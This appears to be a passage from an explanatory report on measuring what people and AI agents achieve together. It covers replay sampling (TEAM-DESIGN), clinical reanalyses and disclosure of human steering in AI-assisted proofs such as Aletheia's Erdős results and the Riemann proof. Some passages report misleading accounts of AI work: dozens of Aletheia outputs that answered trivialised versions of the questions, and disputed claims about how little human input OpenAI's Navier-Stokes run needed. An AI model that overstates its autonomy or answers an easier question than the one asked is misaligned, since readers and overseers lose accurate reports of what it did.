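The formula applies only to teams that beat both partners. It gives no credit to a team that is slightly less accurate than the person but needs 20 minutes instead of four hours, although many offices would welcome that. A tester should therefore report the time spent in all three conditions next to the scores. Those times depend partly on how failures are counted. In CentaurEval, the average time fell from 53 minutes to 47 when people had the agent, but each failure counted as a full hour, so part of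 the saving reflects the higher pass rate.

### Giving the agent the information in advance

J − A combines different kinds of help. The manager told the agent about the mountain pass, but she could have included that in her request. She also objected to the brochure's range figure, which she could not have done until the agent found it.

A fourth condition helps to separate the two. The tester writes down everything the person would have told the agent, gives it to the agent at the start and lets it work alone. If B is the score with this written brief, then

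J − A = (B − A) + (J − B).

B − A is the value of the information. J − B is the value of having the person supply it during the run, plus any other help she gives then, such as rejecting a bad draft. If A is 72, B is 79 and J is 81, seven points of the nine-point gain come from information that a longer request could have contained, and two come from the person's presence during the run.

The result depends on what goes into the brief. If the tester copies it from a finished conversation, it will include "ignore the brochure", which nobody could have written beforehand. This tests whether timing matters when the information is the same. If the manager writes the brief before the run, it will contain only what she knew and thought to mention, which tests whether she could have avoided steering by writing it.

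In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, three junior researchers used a research agent for two weeks. The study compared 203 of their first requests with the final versions they wrote after reading the agent's answers. In 176 cases, the final version contained new information. Of those, 45% added scope, such as a period or place, 37% added technical terms, and 33% added preferences about the answer. A user probably knows from the start which country she means, but she may learn the right technical term only from the agent's first report. The logs don't show which additions came from what users already knew and which came from the agent's answers.

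The study then measured B − A by giving three agents full research requests and versions with details removed. Removing the scope or replacing technical terms with general ones usually made the answers fit the full request much less well, while removing preferences had a smaller effect. For the two agents that cite sources, the citations supported the claims about as often as they did with the full requests, so the missing details mainly reduced how well the reports fit the request. The agents seldom detected that anything was missing.

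No person steered those runs, so they provide no value for J. IDRBench provides no value for B. In SteER's tests, the fuller profile may have left out some of what the simulated user knew.

The benchmark by Trinh and colleagues comes closer, using a simulated person. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 88.7% of the database tasks when the request contained all the necessary information and 35.3% when the agent had to ask for some of it. Models almost never solved these tasks without the missing information, so A, the score without it, is close to zero. Asking therefore recovered about 40% of the gain in score that the full information provided. On programming tasks, the scores were 84.7% and 5.3%, so asking recovered about 6%.

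J − B is strongly negative in both cases, mainly because the agent asked too little. These figures don't apply to a user who interrupts, because she can volunteer information. But supplying facts one at a time can also lower accuracy. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) reports that when some facts depended on others, a model that asked for them in the wrong order was less accurate, even if it eventually obtained them all.

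### How TEAM-DESIGN fills in the missing conditions

A controlled study can assign tasks to every condition, but an office that already uses an agent records only the results of people and the agent working together. To estimate the gains from combining them, the office has to repeat some tasks with the agent alone and some with a person alone. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, call these repetitions replays and propose a method, TEAM-DESIGN, for choosing which ones to run.

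Running the agent on the bus request again without interruptions costs a few dollars, while a human-alone replay could take a staff member half a day. The human-alone replay also needs someone new, because the manager has already read the agent's report.

TEAM-DESIGN starts with a pilot, a small set of tasks done in all three conditions. The tester uses the pilot to estimate the two gains and to learn how well the record of a joint run, such as its length or number of tool calls, predicts the agent-alone and human-alone results. Each later task then gets one probability of being replayed by the agent alone and another of being replayed by the human alone. A separate random draw decides whether each replay happens, so a task may get neither, one or both.

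The rule for each probability, q, balances precision against cost. As q rises, the uncertainty that replays can remove shrinks in proportion to 1/q, while the expected cost grows in proportion to q. A sum of the form a/q + bq is smallest at q = √(a/b), which leads to

q = √( λ × s / (η × d² × c) ).

| Symbol | Meaning | Effect of a larger value on q |
|---|---|---|
| s | Expected squared error in predicting the missing result | Raises it |
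| c | Cost of the replay | Lowers it |
| d | Estimated distance between the gain and the improvement the office requires | Lowers it |
| λ | Weight on this comparison, where the weights for the two comparisons add up to 1 | Raises it |
| η | A price that keeps total spending within the budget | Lowers it |

This λ is unrelated to the one in the net-gain formula. The office should replay a task more often when the missing result is hard to predict, the replay takes few resources, and the comparison is close to failing. If two requests differ only in how long a person would need, a four-hour request is half as likely as a one-hour request to get a human-alone replay. The method keeps q between a small minimum and 1, and adds a constant to d² so that a comparison that looks very close doesn't take almost the whole budget.

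Because the office replays some tasks more often than others, a plain average of the replayed results would be misleading. TEAM-DESIGN therefore gives every task a score:

score = T − m − (R / q) × (Y − m).

T is the joint result, m is the predicted result without one partner, and Y is the actual result if the task is replayed. R is 1 if the task is replayed and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the joint report was correct (T = 1), the predicted chance that the agent alone would succeed was 0.6, and the chance of a replay, q, was 0.2. Without a replay, the score is 0.4. If the agent alone would fail, a replay gives 0.4 + 5 × 0.6 = 3.4. The expected score is then 0.2 × 3.4 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 1, which is the true difference. A poor prediction makes the scores noisier, but they remain right on average.

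The average score estimates the gain. The office then calculates a lower bound for each of the two gains:

lower bound = average score − 1.645 × (standard deviation of the scores / √n),

where n is the number of tasks. It concludes that joint work beats both alternatives only if both bounds exceed the improvement it requires. Running two tests usually increases the risk of a false positive, but here both must pass, so the risk of wrongly approving joint work stays at about 5% or less in large samples.

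Small gains take a lot of data to establish. By Khosravi and Huo's formula, an 80% chance of confirming both gains requires about 340 tasks if the smaller gain is 10 percentage points, the differences between conditions have a variance of 0.4, and the office replays everything. If the smaller gain is five points, it requires about 1,370. The CollabSkill study of freelance workers had 386 sessions.

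### Six clinical settings and one coding benchmark

Khosravi and Huo also reanalysed two medical studies, covering six settings and 8,723 judgements, in which clinicians judged the same cases with and without AI support. Each judgement is a probability p that a patient has the condition, and its score is 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the patient has it and 0 otherwise.

| Setting | Joint minus clinician alone | Joint minus AI alone |
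|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, design 2, no patient history | +0.0056 | −0.0175 |
| Chest X-ray, design 2, with history | +0.0024 | −0.0143 |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, no history | +0.0185 | −0.0246 |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, with history | +0.0106 | −0.0157 |
| Melanoma, AI support | +0.0836 | −0.0206 |
| Melanoma, AI support with explanations | +0.0713 | −0.0328 |

Assisted clinicians did better on average than clinicians alone in all six settings but worse than the AI alone in all six, so none of the settings showed complementarity. A hospital that compared assisted clinicians only with unassisted ones would conclude that the partnership worked. Two of the gains over clinicians alone were too uncertain to rule out zero. The AI's lead was only about two to three times its standard errors, although Khosravi and Huo describe it as far larger than them. The settings also come from just two studies,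 so the six results are not independent.

CentaurEval found the opposite, with humans and AI doing better together than either did alone. But it selected problems that agents could not solve alone, while the medical studies used a task the AI was already good at. Khosravi and Huo could not test TEAM-DESIGN on CentaurEval, because the published pass rates are averages and do not show the three results together for each task.

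### When simpler sampling does better

To test the method, Khosravi and Huo simulated tasks with known gains. They compared it with even sampling and with Neyman allocation, an older approach that samples more where measurements are uncertain and need few resources but doesn't account for how close each comparison is to failing. The table shows how often each method led to the conclusion that joint work beat both alternatives.

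| Simulated situation | TEAM-DESIGN | Neyman allocation | Even sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gain much smaller than the other | 77.1% | 65.1% | 65.8% |
| The same, with human-alone replays five times as expensive | 57.9% | 54.1% | 45.2% |
| Both gains equally small | 39.1% | 44.4% | 43.7% |
| No real gain over the person (lower is better) | 3.6% | 4.6% | 4.8% |

TEAM-DESIGN helps when one comparison is clearly harder to settle than the other, because it moves replays to the harder one. When both are equally hard, it has no advantage, and chance differences in the pilot can cause it to misallocate replays. A larger pilot reduces this problem. Even in the situation that suited it best, TEAM-DESIGN lost its advantage when the evaluation had 1,000 tasks instead of 3,000, with a success rate of 30.3% compared with 33.1% for even sampling.

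The pilot is also expensive. In the main simulations, its 500 tasks required 1,000 results from people or agents working alone, while the replay budget covered only about 1,200 more. Khosravi and Huo did not count the pilot against that budget. An office that sampled evenly would not need a pilot to set its replay rates, so it could spend much of that money on extra replays. In a simpler simulation that did count the pilot, TEAM-DESIGN still beat an equal split by 76.3% to 60.1%, but one of the two gains in that simulation was five times the other.

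### Tracking the gap and finding its cause

A single evaluation can become outdated when the developer replaces the model. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies repeatedly compare human-only, AI-only and joint teams on their own research tasks, and report the scores and the gaps between them. Companies could probably automate more of the work if AI-only teams pulled ahead, but people would still be contributing if joint teams kept scoring higher.

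The human's contribution depends on the rules of the test. If the person mainly checks the AI's work, the human-AI team's lead suggests that checking improves it. If the two divide the task and work separately, the lead provides no evidence about oversight. Chan and colleagues therefore want testers to set the rules in advance and state how skilled the participants are.

A shrinking gap between the joint and AI-only scores can also mislead. If the joint score rises from 90 to 98 and the AI-only score from 60 to 95, the gap falls from 30 points to 3, partly because the tasks have become too easy to show what a person can add. Using less skilled participants would also shrink the gap. Chan and colleagues recommend varied tasks for this reason. OpenAI's figures for tasks that agents finish unaided are easier to collect but do not measure this gap, because nobody repeated the assisted tasks without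 help.

Even a well-measured gap can have several causes. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) presents the 9A framework, which separates achievement (how well a team performs), attribution (why it performs that way) and assurance (how good the evidence is).

Achievement covers the quality of the research, the computing it used, and the time and experience of the people involved. It includes work that is easy to overlook, such as failed attempts and corrections that nobody recorded.

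Measuring the human's contribution requires comparing conditions that use similar resources. In CentaurEval, extra computing is unlikely to explain why the human and agent together outperformed the agent alone. Together they used 2.20 million tokens per task on average, compared with 0.50 million for the agent alone, but the agent solved only 3.11% of the tasks even with ten attempts at each. IDRBench has no similar check for the effect of extra computing. Asking questions more than doubled the cost of Claude's reports, and an agent that spent the extra money on more searches might have improved too.

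Assurance is how strongly the evidence supports the result. Zheng and colleagues point to A-Lab, an automated laboratory whose developers reported making 41 new compounds from 58 targets. Other researchers disputed the identity and novelty of the products. The developers later clarified in a correction that the compounds were new to the laboratory's prediction platform, not necessarily to science, and a manual reanalysis confirmed 36 of the 40 syntheses that remained in the results. If graders count doubtful successes like these, any gains calculated from them are also doubtful.

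The framework is conceptual, and Zheng and colleagues have not yet tested it in real research. They warn that its reviews and records take time and money, and may not be worthwhile for small tasks that are easy to check.

### Objections to complementarity as a measure

Ferrario and colleagues doubt that complementarity, where a person and an AI together outperform either one alone, should be the main standard for judging their work. It ignores costs and is only a relative measure. If a person gets 10 of 100 answers right, an agent gets 15 and the two together get 20, they achieve complementarity but still get 80 answers wrong. A perfect agent makes complementarity impossible, even though a person who simply accepted its answers would be very reliable. An average can also hide a group of cases in which the team does worse.

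They also object that complementarity can be calculated only afterwards, once the right answers are known. The manager cannot use it at minute 6 to decide whether to overrule the agent, and a past result may no longer hold after a model update. Finally, they argue that researchers lack a good theory of how a person and an AI combine their information, which makes it hard to predict when complementarity will occur.

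Ferrario and colleagues propose treating past complementarity as evidence that a way of working is reliable. They draw on computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in accepting a result if the process behind it usually gives adequate ones. A school board that reads the manager's report could ask whether staff who work this way have done better than staff or agents alone. It could also ask whether anyone trained them, checked the method on similar questions, and tested it again after updates. Complementarity would be neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting the report, and Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators not to make it a legal requirement.

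This gives complementarity a more sensible role, but testers still have to run the three conditions to get evidence. The definition also assumes tasks with right answers and one measure of error, which doesn't suit research reports. The manager alone would be hard to beat on report alignment, while the agent may be the stronger partner on battery calculations. Joint work could beat both partners on one measure but not the other, so a tester should calculate the gain on each measure separately.

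## How should results be reported when a researcher steered the AI to them?

A tester can have other people and agents repeat a bus report, but once the proof of a new theorem is public, nobody can fairly test whether the mathematician would have found it alone. Readers then depend on what the researcher discloses. AI helped produce many important mathematical results in 2026, and mathematicians have argued about how to describe the human contribution to them.

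### Two scales and a card

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) propose a scheme for such disclosures in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* and apply it to their own results. They built Aletheia, Google DeepMind's agent for mathematical research. One part of the agent writes a solution, another checks it and a third revises it. These steps repeat until the checker approves the solution or the agent reaches a limit on attempts.

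The scheme rates autonomy and significance separately. Autonomy has three levels:

- **H, primarily human.** People produce the core mathematics. The AI does minor work, such as searching the literature or writing routine proofs that the authors could have written.
- **C, collaboration.** Both contribute something essential.
- **A, essentially autonomous.** The AI produces the core mathematics without essential human intervention, though people remain responsible for the paper.

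Significance runs from 0, for a result on the level of a student exercise, to 4, for a once-in-a-generation breakthrough. The table shows where the paper places Aletheia's results. The numbered problems are questions the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed.

| Significance | H | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, negligible novelty | | | Erdős 652, 654 and 1040 |
| 1, minor novelty | | | Erdős 1051 |
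| 2, publishable research | Arithmetic volumes, complexity bounds | Independence polynomials, generalization of Erdős 1051 | Eigenweights |
| 3, major advance | | | |
| 4, landmark breakthrough | | | |

The scale rates results by who produced the mathematics, so a human can pose the question without making the result less autonomous. In the eigenweights project, people asked Aletheia to calculate certain constants for three families of mathematical objects, one after another. It solved all three, and the paper rates the result A. If a conversation with an AI leads a mathematician to the key idea but the AI contributes no mathematics of its own, the result is rated H, even if the research would not have happened without that conversation.

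Level C covers different divisions of labour. For independence polynomials, Aletheia supplied an outline with the main ideas, and two mathematicians worked out the rigorous proof. For Erdős 1051, Aletheia solved the original problem, people and another Google model proposed broader versions, and people proved the final theorem. To show these differences, Feng, Trinh and colleagues add a "human-AI interaction card", which lists in order what each side contributed and links to the raw prompts and outputs.

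A card for the transport manager's report might look like this:

| Who | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Manager | Asks whether electric buses are worth it for the district |
| Agent | Plans the research around environmental benefit and takes a driving range from a brochure |
| Manager | Asks for the range at fifteen degrees below zero |
| Agent | Finds winter tests by transit agencies and recalculates the longest route |
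| Manager | Sends back the draft because it leaves out charger costs |
| Agent | Adds the costs and delivers the report |

This would be level C, since the manager redirected the work twice and the agent found the evidence. The card would show a school board that the question about winter came from her, but not how long she spent or whether she had thrown away two earlier reports.

A card's accuracy also depends on the person who fills it in. The card for independence polynomials names Gemini 3 Deep Think as the model that proved the first inequality, while the paper's account of the same project names Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The raw records should resolve such discrepancies, which is a good reason to publish them with the card.

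### Autonomous solutions that people had to find

The Erdős results show how much human work can lie behind a level A. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on 700 problems that a public database listed as open. The agent returned 212 possible solutions. Mathematicians could mark 200 of them as right or wrong, and 137 were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but answered a version of the question that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. Of the remaining 13, nine matched or pointed to solutions already in the literature.

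Four of the 700 problems, or about 0.6%, yielded a new full or partial solution. The mathematicians changed little in those four, which is why the paper rates them A. But someone with only the 212 candidates and no experts to sort them would not have known which four to announce. The paper is unusually open in publishing the whole count and calling the evaluation semi-autonomous. Its classification is slightly inconsistent, though, because a passage explaining the "4" autonomous solutions names five problems, including Erdős 935, which the paper elsewhere lists as a rediscovery. The success rate is out of date because the model behind these runs dates from November 2025, but researchers still need to report failures along with successes.

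The word "autonomous" caused a similar difficulty in First Proof, a project where mathematicians test AI on problems from their own unpublished research. According to *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), the first batch of ten problems was an informal experiment. The organizers made the problems public, gave everyone a week, set no rules for how people should take part and did not grade the answers, so each entrant could decide what counted as autonomous. Google DeepMind called Aletheia's entry autonomous because people pasted in the problems and ran checks on the output but supplied no mathematics.

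That reading is reasonable as long as the checks only accept or reject a finished answer. A person who reads the result of a check and tells the agent which step to repair is steering. Choosing between answers also matters. Aletheia's results on First Proof come from two runs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each run solves five of ten problems, including three that both solve. Together the runs solve seven, but an entrant can submit all seven solutions only if a person or program recognises the correct answer whenever only one run has it. A report should give each run's score and the method of choosing, as well as the combined score.

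For the second batch, from March to June 2026, the organizers turned the project into a formal benchmark. They tested and graded four systems themselves, including OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. With this approach, developers don't decide what counts as autonomous, but it works only for problems set aside for a test, which excludes famous open problems such as the Riemann hypothesis.

### The Riemann hypothesis

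On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files passed and that a second, independently written checker also found no errors. The proof is correct, but a proof checker treats every line the same whoever wrote it, so the check doesn't show what Alpöge and Claude each contributed.

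The main source for that is Alpöge's own statement. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes most of the passages about the division of work, and *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026) quotes one about Alpöge's student years.

| Contribution | Who made it, by Alpöge's account |
|---|---|
| Learning, since student days, the tools that might one day help | Alpöge |
| Pursuing a combination of two quite different ideas from a simpler "toy" problem | Alpöge |
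| Finding the right counterpart of the toy problem in the full problem | Alpöge |
| Turning to chains of "theta lifts" | "Us" |
| The length of the chain | Claude |
| Tens of similarly surprising steps near the end | Claude |
| The formal version in Lean | Both |
| The "new and shocking" idea in the toy problem | Not stated |

Alpöge describes only one of Claude's steps in these passages, its suggestion for how long a chain of theta lifts the proof should use. The proof studies a weighted count of the primes and their powers up to some number X. It builds on an argument by Stepanov, who solved a related problem using multiplicity, which is roughly the number of times a root repeats. Multiplicity has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers, so the proof imitates it with theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Each lift stands in for some multiplicity.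 Claude suggested a chain of length √X, which is a thousand lifts when X is a million. Alpöge expected this one line to astonish other mathematicians.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) concludes that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have achieved this result alone. He describes a brilliant mathematician leading a months-long collaboration, and cites Christian Szegedy, a pioneer of AI for mathematics, who credits Alpöge with making the right choices at the right time. Marcus also stresses the role of Lean and its large library of existing proofs, which most fields lack.

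Häggström (2026) reduces the human part to "judicious and patient prompting" in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*. Mowshowitz collects other reactions, including one from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, who treats the proof mainly as a sign of what AI can do and expects the methods to carry over to anything with a definite test. Yudkowsky and Marcus both think that checkable answers were important, but they disagree about how much of the world can be checked in this way. Yudkowsky's warning would still apply even if Alpöge's guidance had been essential this time.

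Alpöge's statement supports Marcus's claim that the guidance was considerable, but does not show that the guidance was necessary. A person can lead an agent to an idea that the agent would have reached by itself a week later.

An earlier attempt offers a rough comparison. In the summer of 2026, a user named Jarred Sumner asked an unreleased Claude model to work on the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. According to Anthropic, his input was mostly encouragement, such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it did prove a new, weaker result, that at least about two thirds of these zeros lie on the line. This fits Marcus's view, because the model fell short of the goal when nobody gave it mathematical direction. However, this was a single project, and the model may have been weaker than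 the one Alpöge used. The project also came before a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, which is where Alpöge's own timeline of the proof begins.

Rerunning Alpöge's model with no access to anything published after the proof would provide better evidence. Some runs would start with only the problem, others with OpenAI's October result, and others with that result plus either the toy problem or Alpöge's counterpart to it. One success from the problem alone would refute Marcus. Repeated failure would support him less decisively, because even if 20 independent runs all failed, the true chance of success per run could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. If runs succeeded only when given Alpöge's counterpart to the toy problem, that would identify his most important contribution.

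A dated transcript would take less work and would show whether Claude proposed Alpöge's direction before he did, and how many of his other suggestions failed. Testing Szegedy's claim about Alpöge in particular would require other number theorists to try the same model on problems of similar difficulty.

The proof would probably be rated C4 on the Aletheia scales. Marcus and Häggström could both accept that label and still disagree, because C means only that the human and the AI each contributed something essential.

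### The Navier-Stokes dispute

OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof, released in September 2026, led to a dispute about what happened before the successful run. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can break down after a finite time. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each.

OpenAI's model solved it with an approach called forcing, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Scientific American reported that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had first developed this approach. The night before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster posted that he and Alpöge had found such a breakdown in the simpler Euler equations, which many in the field see as a step towards Navier-Stokes. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress within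 the past week and then adopted the method they were using.

Buckmaster also disputed how OpenAI had described the human input. By his account, people at the company first told him that the model had simply received the problem statement, and one of them had told Alpöge that it had needed very little human input. He alleged that it then emerged in the same conversation that a team had worked on the problem and tried several things, starting with the version without a force and first giving the model easier problems. He added that he had not seen the proof and did not know how the model had found it.

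Both descriptions could be accurate. A team can spend days on approaches that fail and then start a final run with only the problem statement. An interaction card for that run would have one human entry and earn an A, although people might have made the most important decision, to add a force, before the run began. To settle this, OpenAI would need to show when the work switched to the forced version, whether a person or the model proposed the switch, and what that person knew about Buckmaster's work by then.

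The Aletheia scale does not account for the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, because it compares an AI's contribution only with that of the people who worked with it. Citations normally credit earlier ideas, but an AI may use an idea without naming its source, and the people who publish the result may not recognise it. Feng, Trinh and colleagues call this "subconscious plagiarism" and warn that a model can reproduce material from its training. They searched Aletheia's reasoning for signs that it had copied the rediscovered Erdős solutions and found none, but they accept that this cannot rule out indirect influence.

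### What a useful disclosure contains

For results at level C or A, Feng, Trinh and colleagues suggest publishing at least the most important raw prompts and the outputs containing the AI's essential insights. They leave the exact standards to mathematicians. The cases above show that readers also need information from before and after the successful run.

| What to disclose | Why it matters | What the bus manager might write |
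|---|---|---|
| Origin of the question and the main ideas | The Navier-Stokes dispute began here | "My question. A neighbouring district told me about the winter tests" |
| Prompts, files and model version | Others can repeat the work | "Full text attached" |
| Each intervention, with its time | A late hint may follow hours of failure | "Minute 6, winter range. Minute 15, charger costs" |
| Failed runs | Four solutions mean less out of 700 attempts than out of ten | "One earlier run, which I stopped at minute 3" |
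| Selection among outputs | Choosing the right answer takes knowledge | "I compared two reports and kept the second" |
| Human time and expertise | Another user needs to know the effort | "About an hour, most of it checking. No engineer" |

Prompts are the easiest item to provide, and they let others run something like the AI-alone condition of a controlled study. Feng, Trinh and colleagues gave their own prompts to Deep Think, an earlier Google system built on the same model. Deep Think solved eight of the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had solved, but none of the three eigenweight questions. For the generalization of Erdős 1051, they found the original conversation too messy to repeat exactly. Steered work will often have this problem, since each message from the person responds to something the agent just wrote. Saved states, such as those in LangGraph, would help because a tester could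 restart the agent from just before an intervention and leave the intervention out.

Reports should also include interventions with no technical content. Sumner contributed no mathematics, but Anthropic thinks his encouragement helped Claude get past its early doubts that it could make progress. That counts as steering under the definition used here because it changed what the agent did next. Someone who tried to repeat the result without that encouragement might see the agent give up.

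Failed attempts are easy to leave out of a report. Claude's work on the zeta function is a good example of how to include them. The published paper's appendix on the discovery describes an earlier session that yielded no partial proof and a search by 23 parallel agents, most of which found only reasons why an approach would not work. The result came from a side question that was not meant to produce it.

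Expert time after the run can be the largest item. Alpöge and another Anthropic mathematician studied Claude's result on the zeta function to understand it and relate it to earlier research. For the Riemann proof, Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. The guide is still a draft, and its argument rests on 13 numbered assumptions, none of which it proves outright. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that people should be able to share a proof, understand it, and gain insight from it. By that standard, explaining the proof is part of the result. Even readers satisfied with the computer's check should know how many expert hours it takes to make such a proof usable.

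Researchers cannot be relied on to remember all this accurately. The data analysts whom Herdagdelen and colleagues studied seldom mentioned the agent that had influenced their decisions. People also have incentives to understate the human contribution. Feng, Trinh and colleagues note that AI companies gain from exaggerating what their systems can do, and that mathematicians can get more attention by overstating the AI's part in their own work. A timestamped log of messages that the software writes during the run would be harder to distort than a summary from memory, though it would still omit in-person conversations and runs on another account.

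Full disclosure would be excessive for most reports. The bus manager's table takes her five minutes to fill in, which is reasonable before a school board spends money on twelve buses, but not for a question about tomorrow's weather. A research group with thousands of runs could publish counts and a short summary, and keep the complete logs for reviewers. Groups that claim more autonomy for their AI should have to show more of the log.

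A disclosure should also name a person who is accountable for the result. People wrote the final versions of all the Aletheia papers, including the one whose mathematics came entirely from the agent, because the mathematicians involved hold that only a human can be accountable for a paper. The paper on the zeta function lists Claude as its author and, in the acknowledgments, thanks the people who worked with it. A reader who finds a wrong citation can write to those people, but the author line does not identify who has agreed to correct it.
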